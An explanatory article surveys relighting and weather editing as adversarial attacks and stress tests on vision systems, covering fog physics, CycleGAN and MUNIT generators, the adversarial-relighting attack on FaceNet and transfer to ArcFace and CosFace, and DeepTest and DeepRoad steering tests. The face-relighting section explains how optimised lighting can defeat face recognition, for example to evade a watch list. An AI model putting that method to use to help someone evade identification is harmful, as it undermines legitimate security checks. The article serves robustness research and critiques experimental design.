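# Relighting and weather editing as adversarial attacks on vision systems

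## How a change of light or weather becomes an attack

A vision system is a program that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as whose face it shows, where the pedestrians are, or how far to turn a steering wheel. That judgement can change when the light or weather in the image changes, even if every object stays where it was. Researchers make such changes deliberately to learn when a system fails, and sometimes to show how a person could make it fail. Some relight a photograph, altering its illumination while keeping its objects, shapes and materials. Others use image-to-image translation, in which a trained network turns an image of one kind, such as a sunny road, into another, such as the same road in snow.

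*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) shows a road photographed in sunshine next to the same road after an image generator has added fog. AutoPilot, an open-source neural network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image, returns clearly different angles for the two images. A human driver would steer the same way in both, since fog doesn't change the road's curve.

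### Why the usual limit does not fit

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. Most research also requires the new image to lie within a small distance ε of the original, which commonly means that no pixel may change by more than ε. This requirement assumes that a tiny change cannot alter what the image shows, so if the system's answer changes, the system is at fault. For a steering model, which outputs a number rather than a category, Machiraju and Balasubramanian count an attack as successful when the predicted angle shifts by at least a chosen amount.

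Their fog is far outside any such limit. The mean squared difference between a sunny image and its foggy version comes to about 3,000, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255. The square root of that is 55, so a typical value moved by about 55 levels. For colour photographs researchers typically set ε at 16 levels or fewer. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, conclude that small additions to pixels cannot describe changes of lighting and weather at all, and they propose a more general form. In slightly different notation, it is to choose settings z from an allowed set Z so as to make

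L( f(G(x, z)), y )

as large as possible. Here x is the original image and y the right answer for it. The target model f is the system under attack or test, L measures its error, and G is the relighting or weather model. What z contains depends on G. It might be the density of fog, or, for a face, a short list of coefficients (spherical harmonics) that describe how much light arrives from each direction. An optimised condition is a z that such a search returns.

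The older pixel attack is the special case G(x, z) = x + z, with z kept small. In a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size Machiraju and Balasubramanian used, that attack can adjust 49,152 values. A weather model usually has far fewer settings, and each one changes the whole picture, so a search cannot just add noise to individual pixels.

Restricting the search to pictures that G can make is only a partial safeguard, because G can make bad pictures too. If G smears the lane markings at some unusual settings, a search that rewards error will tend to find those settings, and the result will still be labeled "heavy rain". Dropping the pixel limit also removes the argument that the right answer must have stayed the same, so anyone who attacks with weather has to show this in some other way.

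### Attackers and testers

An attacker uses this optimisation to make a particular system fail, while someone running a stress test uses it to find conditions under which a system fails, without assuming that anyone would cause them on purpose.

To show that an attack is a threat, one has to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which Carlini and colleagues call a threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the target's internals, such as its gradients, which show how each setting affects the error. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on one model and tries it on another. How the attack is delivered matters just as much. Someone who uploads a portrait to a face-recognition service can relight the image file digitally, so the lighting doesn't have to be physically possible, but the picture does have to get past whoever inspects it.

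An attacker can't control the weather, so using generated fog against a car would require feeding altered images into its camera stream, and someone with that much access has simpler ways to do harm. Carlini and colleagues remark that real adversaries may have little financial motive to fool self-driving cars, although the scenario is often repeated. Searching for weather that makes driving models fail therefore makes most sense as a stress test. Unlike an attacker, the tester must show that the condition can occur where the system will run and that the system's output under that condition is wrong.

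Nature does not optimise light or weather to cause errors, but Carlini and colleagues argue that testers have reason to do so because random testing can miss rare failures. They give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A search optimised to find errors may reveal the difference. They add that if a strong adversary tries and fails to break a system, that is good evidence that no unforeseen randomness will break it either.

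The meaning of a search result depends on the allowed set Z. Finding no failure is evidence of robustness only to the conditions in Z, and only if the search was good. A failure that the search does find is proof that the system can fail within Z, but Z may include conditions that no camera will ever record.

### The generators

Training a network on before-and-after pairs would require pictures of the same street, with the same parked cars and passers-by, in both sun and snow, and such pairs are very rare. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only a collection of sunny pictures and a separate collection of snowy ones. One network, G, turns sunny images into snowy ones. A discriminator network learns to distinguish G's output from real snow pictures, and G is trained to make this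 harder.

That contest alone does not make G preserve the scene. G could turn each sunny street into a convincing picture of a different snowy street, and its output as a whole would still match the snowy collection. Zhu and colleagues therefore train another network, F, to convert the images back, and penalise any difference between x and F(G(x)). They apply the same penalty in the other direction, starting from snowy images. This keeps the layout of the scene in place, because a street that G has replaced is hard to recover. It does not ensure that the snow is correct, since the penalty allows any change that F can undo.

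UNIT represents images in a latent space, a numerical space internal to the generator. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which used UNIT to add rain and snow to driving footage, explains that the method assumes two pictures of one scene in different weather correspond to the same point in that space. An encoder maps the sunny picture to the point, and a generator for rainy images turns the point back into a picture. This process has no weather setting to vary, so *DeepRoad* translates the footage and compares the steering angles before and after, without any search.

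MUNIT supplies the missing setting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018) objected in *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* that earlier methods gave one fixed output per input, although a sunny street has many possible rainy versions. MUNIT represents an image with a content code, which holds what both kinds of image share, and a style code, which holds the appearance particular to one kind. To translate an image, it keeps the content code and combines it with a style code from the target kind, either drawn at random or taken from an example picture. The style code can then serve as z, and using one style for a whole drive suits weather better than choosing a new one for every frame.

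*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that the content code is only assumed to hold things like the image's label. Training encourages this split between content and style but does not guarantee it. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) searches over style codes and acknowledges that a single code is hard to interpret, since it may mix light effects, the amount of rain and the cloud pattern.

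Latent diffusion models are the newer kind of generator. A diffusion model learns to produce images by starting from noise and gradually removing it, and the latent version does this in a compressed space before a decoder produces the pixels. To edit a photograph, a user can encode it, add some noise, and then remove the noise guided by a written instruction such as "dense fog at dusk". An attacker can search over the latent values or over the encoded instruction. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) note in *SCOOTER* that a minor change in the latent space amounts to a high-level change in the picture, and several attacks limit the size of the latent change but not the pixel change. This keeps the image close to what the generator can draw well, but it doesn't ensure that the lighting is physically possible.

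### What real fog does to a picture

Robey and colleagues write that no analytic model describes how to change the weather in an image. For snow lying on a road that is fair enough. Daytime fog, however, has a standard equation, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied to clear photographs of city streets:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

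J is the colour of a point in clear air and I is its colour in fog. A is the atmospheric light, which the droplets scatter towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls with the distance d, at a rate β that grows with the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t has dropped to 5%, so β is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. They define fog as visibility under a kilometre, which makes β at least 0.003 per metre.

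When visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. The fraction t of an object's own light that reaches the camera is then exp(−1.5), or about 22%, at 50 metres, compared with 74% at 10 metres and 5% at 100 metres. The fog's glow adds the same amount to two surfaces at the same distance, so the difference between them is multiplied by exactly t. Suppose a dark car has brightness 0.2, a white van 0.9 and the fog 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 50 metres the car appears at 0.67 and the van at 0.82, so the contrast between them falls from 0.70 to 0.16. At 10 metres it would still be 0.52.

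Adding plausible fog to an image requires knowing how far away everything in it is. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate a distance for every pixel before they add fog. Small errors in distance have little effect. Their estimator was off by about 4 metres on a standard driving benchmark. In fog with 100 metres' visibility, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its light, and an error of that size would change the figure to between 20% and 25%. A rival method made a much larger error by placing the sky 40 to 50 metres away, where it would keep 22% to 30% of its light in the same fog, when it should vanish. The colour must also be right. In more than 2,000 real foggy images, Mohamed and Huang found nearly equal red, green and blue, as expected from droplets that scatter all visible light about equally, so a strong blue tint makes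 synthetic daytime fog look fake.

The equation is limited by two assumptions, that the fog is uniform and that the glow is the same everywhere. Sakaridis and colleagues accept the second as generally valid only during the day.

CycleGAN and MUNIT receive a colour image without distance data. They might infer distance from perspective or the size of cars, but their training doesn't require it. CycleGAN's discriminator judges patches of 70 by 70 pixels, so it probably can't do much to check whether fog thickens correctly with distance across the whole scene. In *Analogical Image Translation for Fog Generation*, Gong, Dai and colleagues (2020) compared both networks with their own method, which uses distance maps in training. They report that the baselines produce grey fog that doesn't appear to change with depth. The comparison puts the baselines at a disadvantage because they had to learn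 fog from computer-rendered scenes and apply it to real ones, and Gong and colleagues judged depth by looking at examples. Still, the result is what one would expect from the networks' design.

### Four questions about a generated condition

Gong and colleagues also asked people which of two pictures looked more like real fog. Most choices favored their method over CycleGAN, but 39% went to CycleGAN's version. An image can look realistic without being accurate, and two other properties also matter.

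Perceptual realism is whether an image looks natural to a viewer, so testing it requires human judgments. Fazlija and colleagues had 346 people judge images from six attacks, three that recolour images and three based on diffusion. None of the six produced images that passed for unmodified photographs.

An image is physically plausible if real light or weather could have produced it in that scene. The fog equation gives a partial check. An image in which the nearest car is faded and the farthest building is sharp cannot show uniform fog, even if it looks realistic. A real photograph can also look fake, such as one of low sun under a storm cloud.

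Some possible conditions almost never occur. Glare from a low sun directly behind a traffic light, on a wet road, might last a few minutes on certain days in certain streets. The maximisation above gives every z in Z equal weight, however rare the condition. Estimating a failure rate requires knowing how often the condition arises, for instance the share of driving hours with visibility under 100 metres. MUNIT draws its style codes from a probability distribution, but that distribution is used to train the network and does not measure how often each kind of weather occurs.

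The last question is whether the original image's correct answer is still correct after the edit, which is called label preservation. Relighting a face does not change whose face it is. But if a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images to text and can answer questions about them, is asked what time of day it is, relighting changes the correct answer. Fog is a harder case. Mohamed and Huang keep the original boxes around cars and pedestrians when they add fog, at visibilities down to 50 metres. At that density, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps about 0.25 per cent of their contrast. The pedestrian is still in the street, so the label is true, but nobody could confirm it from the picture. A detector that misses the pedestrian does so because the fog has removed the information it needs. That is a real danger on the road, but it is a different fault from misreading a sign in plain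 view.

Fazlija and colleagues' formal definition of an attack without pixel limits requires that people give the edited image the same label as the original and do not perceive it as modified. It doesn't require the change to be physically possible or set any condition on how often it occurs. The definition roughly suits someone who uploads doctored photographs, but for testing driving systems, physical possibility and frequency matter more than whether the image looks natural.

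### Why random settings belong in the experiment

When error rises after a search, some of the rise comes from the edit itself and some from the choice of settings. A random baseline separates the two by applying the same edit to the same images with settings drawn at random.

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compares searched edits with random ones, using rotations and shifts because they are simple enough to search exhaustively. The photographs were rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of the image size. Searching all 775 combinations on a grid for ones that caused errors cut a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 76% to 31%. Accuracy was much higher under random settings, but across the paper's experiments even random edits could reduce it by up to 30%.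 Reporting only the grid result would therefore have attributed to the search harm that careless camera work can cause on its own.

The comparison should also give both methods the same number of tries. Engstrom and colleagues include an intermediate attack that draws k random settings and keeps the worst. If a weather search tries 500 settings on each image, it should be compared with the worst of 500 random ones, because comparing it with a single random draw would make the optimiser look better than it is. In their experiments, an exhaustive grid search also beat the gradient-based attack, which got stuck at local maxima of the loss. A gradient search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, even with only three settings to adjust.

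With a learned generator, the random baseline cannot show whether the target model is reacting to the weather or to other changes the generator makes. Every translated image, random or optimised, has been through a network that may soften textures or redraw small objects. A further control is to pass the sunny photograph through the generator and have it produce a sunny image again. Any error the target model makes on that image cannot come from the weather.

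## Relighting faces to defeat face recognition

Light on a face, like fog in a street, can be modelled with a formula, so a program can relight a portrait without a learned generator. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) searched the formula's settings for light that stops a recognition system from matching two photographs of the same person. The attack hides a person's identity without trying to imitate anyone else's. It could help someone evade a watch list or keep software from linking pictures they post online. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep faces from being recognised, lists it among the tools for the second purpose.

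### Nine numbers for the light

The attack treats skin as a matte, or Lambertian, surface, which looks equally bright from every viewing angle. The brightness of a pixel is then

I = R · s(n, ℓ)

R is the reflectance, the share of incoming light that the skin sends back at that point. The shading s is the amount of light the point receives. It depends on the normal n, which is the direction the skin faces there, and on the lighting ℓ. If the lighting changes to ℓ′ and the face stays still, R is the same before and after, and it cancels:

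I′ = I · s(n, ℓ′) / s(n, ℓ)

The program multiplies each pixel by the ratio of new shading to old, so it never has to work out the colour of the skin.

The lighting ℓ is a list of nine coefficients. Each is the weight of one spherical harmonic, and the harmonics are a standard set of patterns on a sphere, running from uniform light to finer variation. Zhou, Hadap and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Single-Image Portrait Relighting*, built the relighting method, known as DPR, on which the attack rests. Their shading formula simplifies to

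s = a + bx + cy + dz + five second-order terms

Here (x, y, z) is the surface normal, scaled to length 1, with x pointing to the right of the picture, y up and z towards the camera. The coefficient a is the average light over all directions, while b, c and d shift the light towards the right, the top and the front. The second-order terms add patterns such as light from both sides with little from above or below. Nine numbers can approximate the shading well because a matte surface blurs the light that falls on it. Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan's *An Efficient Representation for Irradiance Environment Maps* showed that these numbers reproduce the shading of matte objects under distant light with an average error of about 1%.

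Suppose the original light is soft and slightly stronger from the front, with a = 0.7, d = 0.3 and everything else zero. The new light differs only in b, which rises from 0 to 0.4, brightening the right of the picture and darkening the left. Three points on the face, each with an original pixel value of 150, change as follows.

| Point | Normal (x, y, z) | Old shading | New shading | Ratio | New pixel value |
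|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of forehead | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 150 |
| Right cheek | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.26 | 188 |
| Left cheek | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 112 |

A mole on the left cheek with a value of 60 would drop to 45. It would still be 40% as bright as the skin around it, so it would remain visible. With smooth shading and correct normals, this method can't move a nose or erase a scar, which is a good reason to think the person's identity stays the same.

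### How the search works

FaceNet, the recognition model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, turns a face into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Its training makes photographs of one person produce arrows that point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures the agreement, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. Writing φ for the model, the attack looks for the lighting ℓ′ that makes

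sim( φ(I′), φ(I) )

as small as possible, on condition that no coefficient moves by more than ε from its estimated original value. In the general form given earlier, ℓ′ plays the part of the settings z, and multiplication by the shading ratio plays the part of G.

The search takes ten steps. At each step, it computes how the similarity changes with each coefficient, then moves every coefficient by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the similarity, so a coefficient can end at most ε from its start. Zhang and colleagues call this version AQ-ARA, for albedo-quotient-based adversarial relighting attack (albedo means reflectance). It is a white-box attack because it needs FaceNet's gradients. In one of their examples, it lowered the similarity between two pictures of the same person from 0.81 to 0.41.

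A second version, AP-ARA, replaces the ten steps with one pass through a network. One part of the network estimates the light in the photograph, another converts that estimate into an adversarial light, and a third redraws the face. Zhang and colleagues trained the first and third parts as an ordinary relighting system, then froze them and trained the second to lower FaceNet's similarity score while keeping the average pixel change small. Once trained, the network does not need FaceNet's gradients. It also has no ε, so only the pixel penalty used in training limits its changes.

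### What the relit faces did to the recognisers

For the test, Zhang and colleagues used 16 photographs of each person from two public collections, CelebA and VGGFace2. They relit eight, left the other eight alone, and compared every relit picture with every untouched one. The 500 people in the VGGFace2 test set would give 16 million pairs, of which 32,000 show the same person.

They report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct matches against false matches as the match threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen pair of different people. A perfect system scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are the results on CelebA, with the attack always developed on FaceNet.

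| Light | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 |
| Random, ε = 0.4 | 0.9928 | 0.9258 | 0.9424 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.8769 | 0.8842 |
| AQ-ARA, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 |
| AQ-ARA, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 |
| AP-ARA, face-adaptive version | 0.9633 | 0.8527 | 0.8668 |

With the original photographs, FaceNet ranks a same-person pair below a different-person pair about once in 290 comparisons. Random light at ε = 0.8 raises that to about once in 20, and optimised light at the same ε raises it to more than once in four. VGGFace2 shows the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.9736 for originals, 0.9116 for random light and 0.6789 for optimised light. These figures don't directly give a working system's error rate, because such a system uses one fixed threshold, usually a strict one, while the AUC averages over all thresholds.

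Some of the gap between random and optimised light comes from the size of the change. A coefficient drawn evenly from the allowed range moves by ε/2 on average, whereas the optimiser can push all nine coefficients to the limit. A fairer comparison is between random light at ε = 0.8, where the average shift is 0.4, and optimised light at ε = 0.4, where no shift can exceed 0.4. FaceNet's AUC is 0.9506 with the random light and 0.8952 with the optimised light, and on VGGFace2 the figures are 0.9116 and 0.8339. The search therefore does find particularly harmful combinations, but its advantage is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

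The baseline has two other weaknesses. It appears to try only one random light per face, while the optimiser takes ten guided steps. Zhang and colleagues also describe two ways of rendering the randomly lit faces, one using the ratio formula and the other using DPR, which includes a trained network. If they rendered the random faces with the network and the optimised ones with the formula, part of the difference in results may come from the rendering method.

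Random light at ε = 0.1 hardly changes the lighting, so it is a rough control for damage from the relighting step itself. It lowers AUC on CelebA by only 0.0003 for FaceNet and 0.0015 for ArcFace. It is unclear whether the relighting step does more damage, such as smeared features or noisy shadows, when the lighting changes more.

### Why the damage transfers

ArcFace and CosFace are face-recognition models trained with different objectives from FaceNet's. At ε = 0.8, light optimised against FaceNet lowers the AUC of all three models on CelebA to about 0.73. Optimisation accounts for less of the drop in ArcFace and CosFace, which started lower and lost more under random light. Going from random to optimised light lowers AUC by a further 0.226 for FaceNet, 0.147 for ArcFace and 0.151 for CosFace, so about two-thirds of the extra drop transfers to the other two models. At ε = 0.4, about nine-tenths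 of it transfers.

Such strong transfer is evidence against the search having merely found a quirk in FaceNet. The models may share a weakness to certain kinds of light, perhaps because their training photographs contain few examples. Or the relit pictures may have lost information that any recogniser needs, as when half a face goes nearly black. Distinguishing these two explanations would require testing how well people match the same relit faces.

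ArcFace's score of 0.9459 on untouched photographs is also surprisingly low, since ArcFace is newer than FaceNet and generally more accurate. Perhaps the images were prepared in a way that suited FaceNet better. If so, the transfer figures were measured on models that were already performing below their best.

AP-ARA lowers FaceNet's AUC on CelebA by only 0.033, but it lowers ArcFace's and CosFace's by about 0.09 each, although it used neither model in training. These larger drops could come from general fragility in the two models or from detail lost when the network redraws the face. Redrawing each face under its own original light would distinguish between these explanations.

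Zhang and colleagues also compared an AP-ARA network that adapts the light to each face with a simpler one that does not. On VGGFace2, FaceNet's AUC was 0.9156 with the adaptive network and 0.9319 with the simpler one, but the two performed about the same on CelebA. Much of the attack's effect seems to come from light that makes faces in general harder to recognize.

### Which directions do most harm

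To see where the search moves the light, Zhang and colleagues drew a plain sphere under the original light and again under the optimised light, and marked the spot where the two images differed most. They repeated this for many faces and counted the marks. At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, the marks gather at four positions around the centre of the sphere. At 0.4 and 0.8, they spread out, and most fall towards the bottom. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognition is most sensitive to light from below.

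The finding is plausible, as people rarely take portraits lit from underneath. But the method records the size of the difference and ignores its sign, so a mark at the bottom could mean that light was added there or taken away. The four positions may also result partly from the optimiser. When b, c and d all move by the full ε, the tilt of the light changes along a diagonal of a cube, and seen from the front those diagonals meet the sphere at four points around the centre. An optimiser that could turn the light in any direction might give a different map. Moving one lamp around the face and measuring the similarity at each position would test the finding directly.

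### Where the light model fails

The formula assumes that light comes from far away, so two patches of skin that face the same way receive the same amount. A phone screen held below the chin breaks this assumption. If the screen is 30 centimetres from the chin and 45 from the forehead, the forehead gets 44% as much light as the chin, ignoring any difference in angle.

Real skin also shines, particularly on the nose and forehead, but a matte model has no highlights or cast shadows. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce cast shadows, and show a face on which the shadow of a pair of glasses stays in place as the light moves. A single lamp placed low or to one side would cast the nose's shadow across the face, so the model is least accurate for the strong directional light that AQ-ARA tends to choose. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced one optimised light with a lamp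 on a robotic arm, the similarity fell by much less than in the digital version.

The normals are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues estimate them by fitting a generic 3D face model to the photograph. *SfSNet* (Sengupta, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2017) reports an average error of about 26 degrees for a model of this kind on photographs taken under harsh light. In the worked example, the left cheek faces 37 degrees away from the camera and its pixel falls from 150 to 112. If the estimated angle were 26 degrees too large or too small, the pixel would fall to 86 or 139 respectively. An optimiser can exploit such errors because it searches only for a change to the picture that makes the recogniser fail.

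The limit ε doesn't fix these problems, because it restricts how far each coefficient moves, not whether the resulting lighting is physically possible. With a = 0.7 and ε = 0.8, the search may lower a to −0.1. Since a is the average over all directions, the face would then receive a negative total amount of light. With the other coefficients unchanged, the shading of skin facing straight to the side would fall from 0.7 to −0.1, and the formula would multiply its pixels by −0.14.

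Impossible light can also appear at ε = 0.4. A distant lamp of strength 1 adds 1/4 to a and tilts the light towards itself by 1/2. For any combination of lamps, the total tilt, which is the length of the arrow (b, c, d), can't exceed 2a. Starting again from a = 0.7 and d = 0.3, the search can set a = 0.3, b = 0.4, c = 0.4 and d = 0.7. The tilt is then 0.9, but real lamps could produce at most 0.6. This example shows that the constraint allows impossible light, but not how often the search chose it. An optimiser that pushes coefficients to their limits is more likely to choose impossible light than a random draw is.

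### Newer attacks and newer relighters

Recognition models have improved since Zhang and colleagues' 2021 results, but light still affects them. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) tested a recent ArcFace-type model on real police photographs of African American and Caucasian women. Among the 1,000 same-person pairs in each group that were closest in brightness, the average similarity score was 1.4% higher than usual for African American women and 4.2% higher for Caucasian women. The gap between the groups' scores shrank by 47%. The photographs had nominally controlled lighting, so the results show that even modest differences matter, but not what an extreme light would do. The pairs were also selected for matching brightness, and such pictures may be alike in other ways, such as having been taken on the same day.

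The closest successor to the 2021 attack, *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead targets software that puts one person's face on another's body. Lyu and colleagues want to protect portraits from this software. Because it has to extract an identity from the portrait, they optimise the light against eight face-recognition models and rely on the attack transferring to face swappers. They still relight with DPR, using the same nine coefficients, but restrict them more carefully. They fix two, including the average light, which they set to 1, and penalise the other seven for leaving the range typical of DPR's training lights.

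This prevents the negative average in the example above. But the penalty is soft and can never exceed 1. For a coefficient outside the permitted range, it equals 1 − exp(−k²/2), where k is the distance from the training average in standard deviations. That is 0.86 at two standard deviations and 0.99 at three, so moving a coefficient further out after that adds almost nothing to the penalty. The penalty also treats each coefficient separately, so a combination that no real light would produce can pass if each value is ordinary by itself. Lyu and colleagues also add faint pixel noise to the relit portrait, so the success of the whole attack doesn't measure the effect of lighting alone.

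Other recent attacks do not use explicit light settings. *DiffAttack* (2026) describes a group of methods that alter a face in the latent space of a diffusion model, where one change can affect light, skin texture and the shape of the face together. This gives an attacker more freedom but weakens the argument that the edited picture still shows the same person. That argument was fairly easy to defend for attacks based on the shading ratio. Researchers have also applied adversarial relighting to 3D face scanners, which measure a face by projecting a pattern of light onto it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) treats interference with that pattern as an extension of relighting, although it corrupts the measured shape of the face as well as its appearance.

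Newer relighting methods go beyond nine lighting coefficients. *SynthLight* (2025) trains a diffusion model on computer-rendered faces to redraw a portrait under new light. *3DPR* (2025) predicts how a face would look under one lamp at a time, then adds these pictures together in proportion to the light arriving from each direction. This is physically sound because light from separate lamps adds up, and each one-lamp picture can include highlights and cast shadows. The method would also give an attack a better set of allowed lighting conditions, because limiting the search to lamp strengths of zero or more would rule out negative light.

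Such an attack would still depend on the accuracy of the one-lamp pictures. *FusionRelight* (2026) compares several current relighters with real one-lamp photographs of 32 people who were not in its own model's training data. In further examples without reference photographs, one system added strong local highlights and another smoothed away detail in the face and hair. *3DPR* reports that an earlier relighter, Lite2Relight, distorted people's features under strongly directional light. If an attack used a relighter with that fault, the search could lower the similarity by making the portrait look like somebody else, and rejecting the match would then be correct.

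## Testing driving models on footage translated into rain, snow and fog

A road scene translated from sun into snow has no recorded right answer, unlike a relit portrait, where the tester still knows whose face it is. In the Udacity dataset, dashboard video released for a driving competition, every frame comes with the steering angle that a human driver chose in sunshine. Nobody drove the same stretch in the generated snow, so the right angle for those conditions isn't known for certain.

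Software testers often get round this problem with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when an input changes. They can check a program that computes sines without a table of sines, for instance, because sin(−x) must equal −sin(x) for every x. For a steering model f and a translation G from sun to snow, the strictest rule is f(G(x)) = f(x), meaning the same road and the same angle. No model would pass that, and none needs to, since a car can follow a road safely at slightly different angles. Testers therefore count an error only when

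| f(G(x)) − f(x) | > ε

Here ε is a tolerance in degrees, unrelated to the pixel limit of the same name. The invented example below shows how much the result depends on this tolerance. Positive angles are right turns.

| Frame | Human driver | Model in sun | Model in snow | Change from sun to snow | Snow compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1° | 3° | 2° | 3° |
| 2 | 0° | 2° | −5° | 7° | 5° |
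| 3 | 6° | −6° | 6° | 12° | 0° |
| 4 | 10° | 12° | −3° | 15° | 13° |
| 5 | 15° | 14° | −11° | 25° | 26° |
| 6 | 12° | 0° | 1° | 1° | 11° |

The rule counts four errors at a tolerance of 5°, three at 10° and one at 20°. At 10°, it wrongly counts frame 3, where the model steers correctly in snow and wrongly in sun, and misses frame 6, where the model is wrong in both. Comparing the snow angle with the human's angle would also give three errors at 10°, but in frames 4, 5 and 6. That comparison assumes the human would have steered the same way in snow.

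### Fog and rain from image filters

In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Pei and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three models from the Udacity competition. They made fog and rain by combining Adobe Photoshop filters, then compared each model's steering angle with the human driver's. They accepted a squared error of up to λ times the model's average squared error on the original footage, so a less accurate model is allowed larger errors.

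Tian and colleagues count 9,018 errors in fog and 6,133 in rain at λ = 1, 4,448 and 741 at λ = 5, and 2,801 and 63 at λ = 10. Fog therefore looks about one and a half times as harmful as rain at the tightest setting and 44 times as harmful at the loosest. Most of the errors at λ = 5 come from one model in each condition, with Rambo accounting for 4,112 of the fog errors and Chauffeur for 650 of the rain errors. Tian and colleagues checked the errors at this setting by eye and judged only 34 of the fog cases and 23 of the rain cases to be false alarms, though they were evaluating their own tool.

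It is unclear how many degrees of error λ allows, because two papers describe Chauffeur's published error differently. *DeepTest* lists a mean squared error of 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°, so λ = 5 would allow an error of nearly 14°. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) gives 0.058 as the same model's published *root* mean squared error. If the 0.06 in *DeepTest* is also a root, λ = 5 allows only about 3°.

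### Snow and rain learned from YouTube

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that relit faces) objected that *DeepTest*'s fog looked like smoke over a dimmed photograph. Its rain was lines drawn on a sharp picture, whereas real rain wets the camera and blurs the view. They replaced *DeepTest*'s filters with UNIT, the translation network described earlier, and trained it on sunny Udacity frames and YouTube footage of heavy snow and rain.

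The YouTube footage consisted of 1,000 frames of snow, all from one 29-minute video of a drive in North Carolina, and 1,000 frames of rain, all from one 69-minute video. The rain set excludes frames in which a wiper crossed the windscreen. UNIT learns whatever distinguishes one collection of images from the other, which here includes the camera, the road and the time of day as well as the weather. A steering model that fails on the translated snow images may therefore be failing because of other features of the North Carolina video rather than the snow.

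The target models were Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman. Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the picture between frames, and passes the result to a convolutional network. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame and predicts the steering angle from the last 100 frames. Rwightman's design isn't public. Zhang and colleagues translated footage of two sunny drives, 15,212 and 5,614 frames long, then counted the frames in which the translation changed a model's steering angle by more than the tolerance.

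| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The models rank in the same order at every tolerance, with Autumn the least consistent and Rwightman the most. Other results depend on the tolerance. Rwightman has about twice as many errors in rain as in snow at a tolerance of 10°, but fewer in rain at every higher tolerance. Chauffeur's error count in snow falls by 86% between 10° and 40°.

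The table doesn't give the number of frames behind each count. Autumn failed in 25% of frames if the rain results cover both drives, and in 94% if they cover only the shorter one. These thousands of errors aren't all separate failures, because Udacity's camera recorded 20 frames a second and one five-second bend can add 100 errors to the total.

In rain, whenever Autumn's steering angle changed by more than 10°, it changed by more than 40°. This is strange, because a model confused by rain should be slightly wrong in some frames and very wrong in others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it keeps no history of earlier frames. Another possibility is that the translation broke its optical flow. UNIT redraws each frame separately, so textures can flicker from one frame to the next, and a flow calculation would register the flicker as motion. Using UNIT to redraw the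 sunny drive as sunny would have tested this, but *DeepRoad* reports no such control.

The size of the change is also odd. *DeepTest* and Haq and colleagues both treat 25° either way as the full range of Udacity's steering angles, although Haq and colleagues could find no documentation of the unit. On that scale, a change of more than 40° would turn the wheels from nearly full left to nearly full right. Either Autumn's output was meaningless, or *DeepRoad*'s degrees measure something else, such as the turn of the steering wheel. *DeepRoad*'s tolerances therefore can't safely be compared with *DeepTest*'s.

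*DeepRoad* doesn't look for the most harmful weather, as Li and colleagues later did, so its counts show what the edit does by itself.

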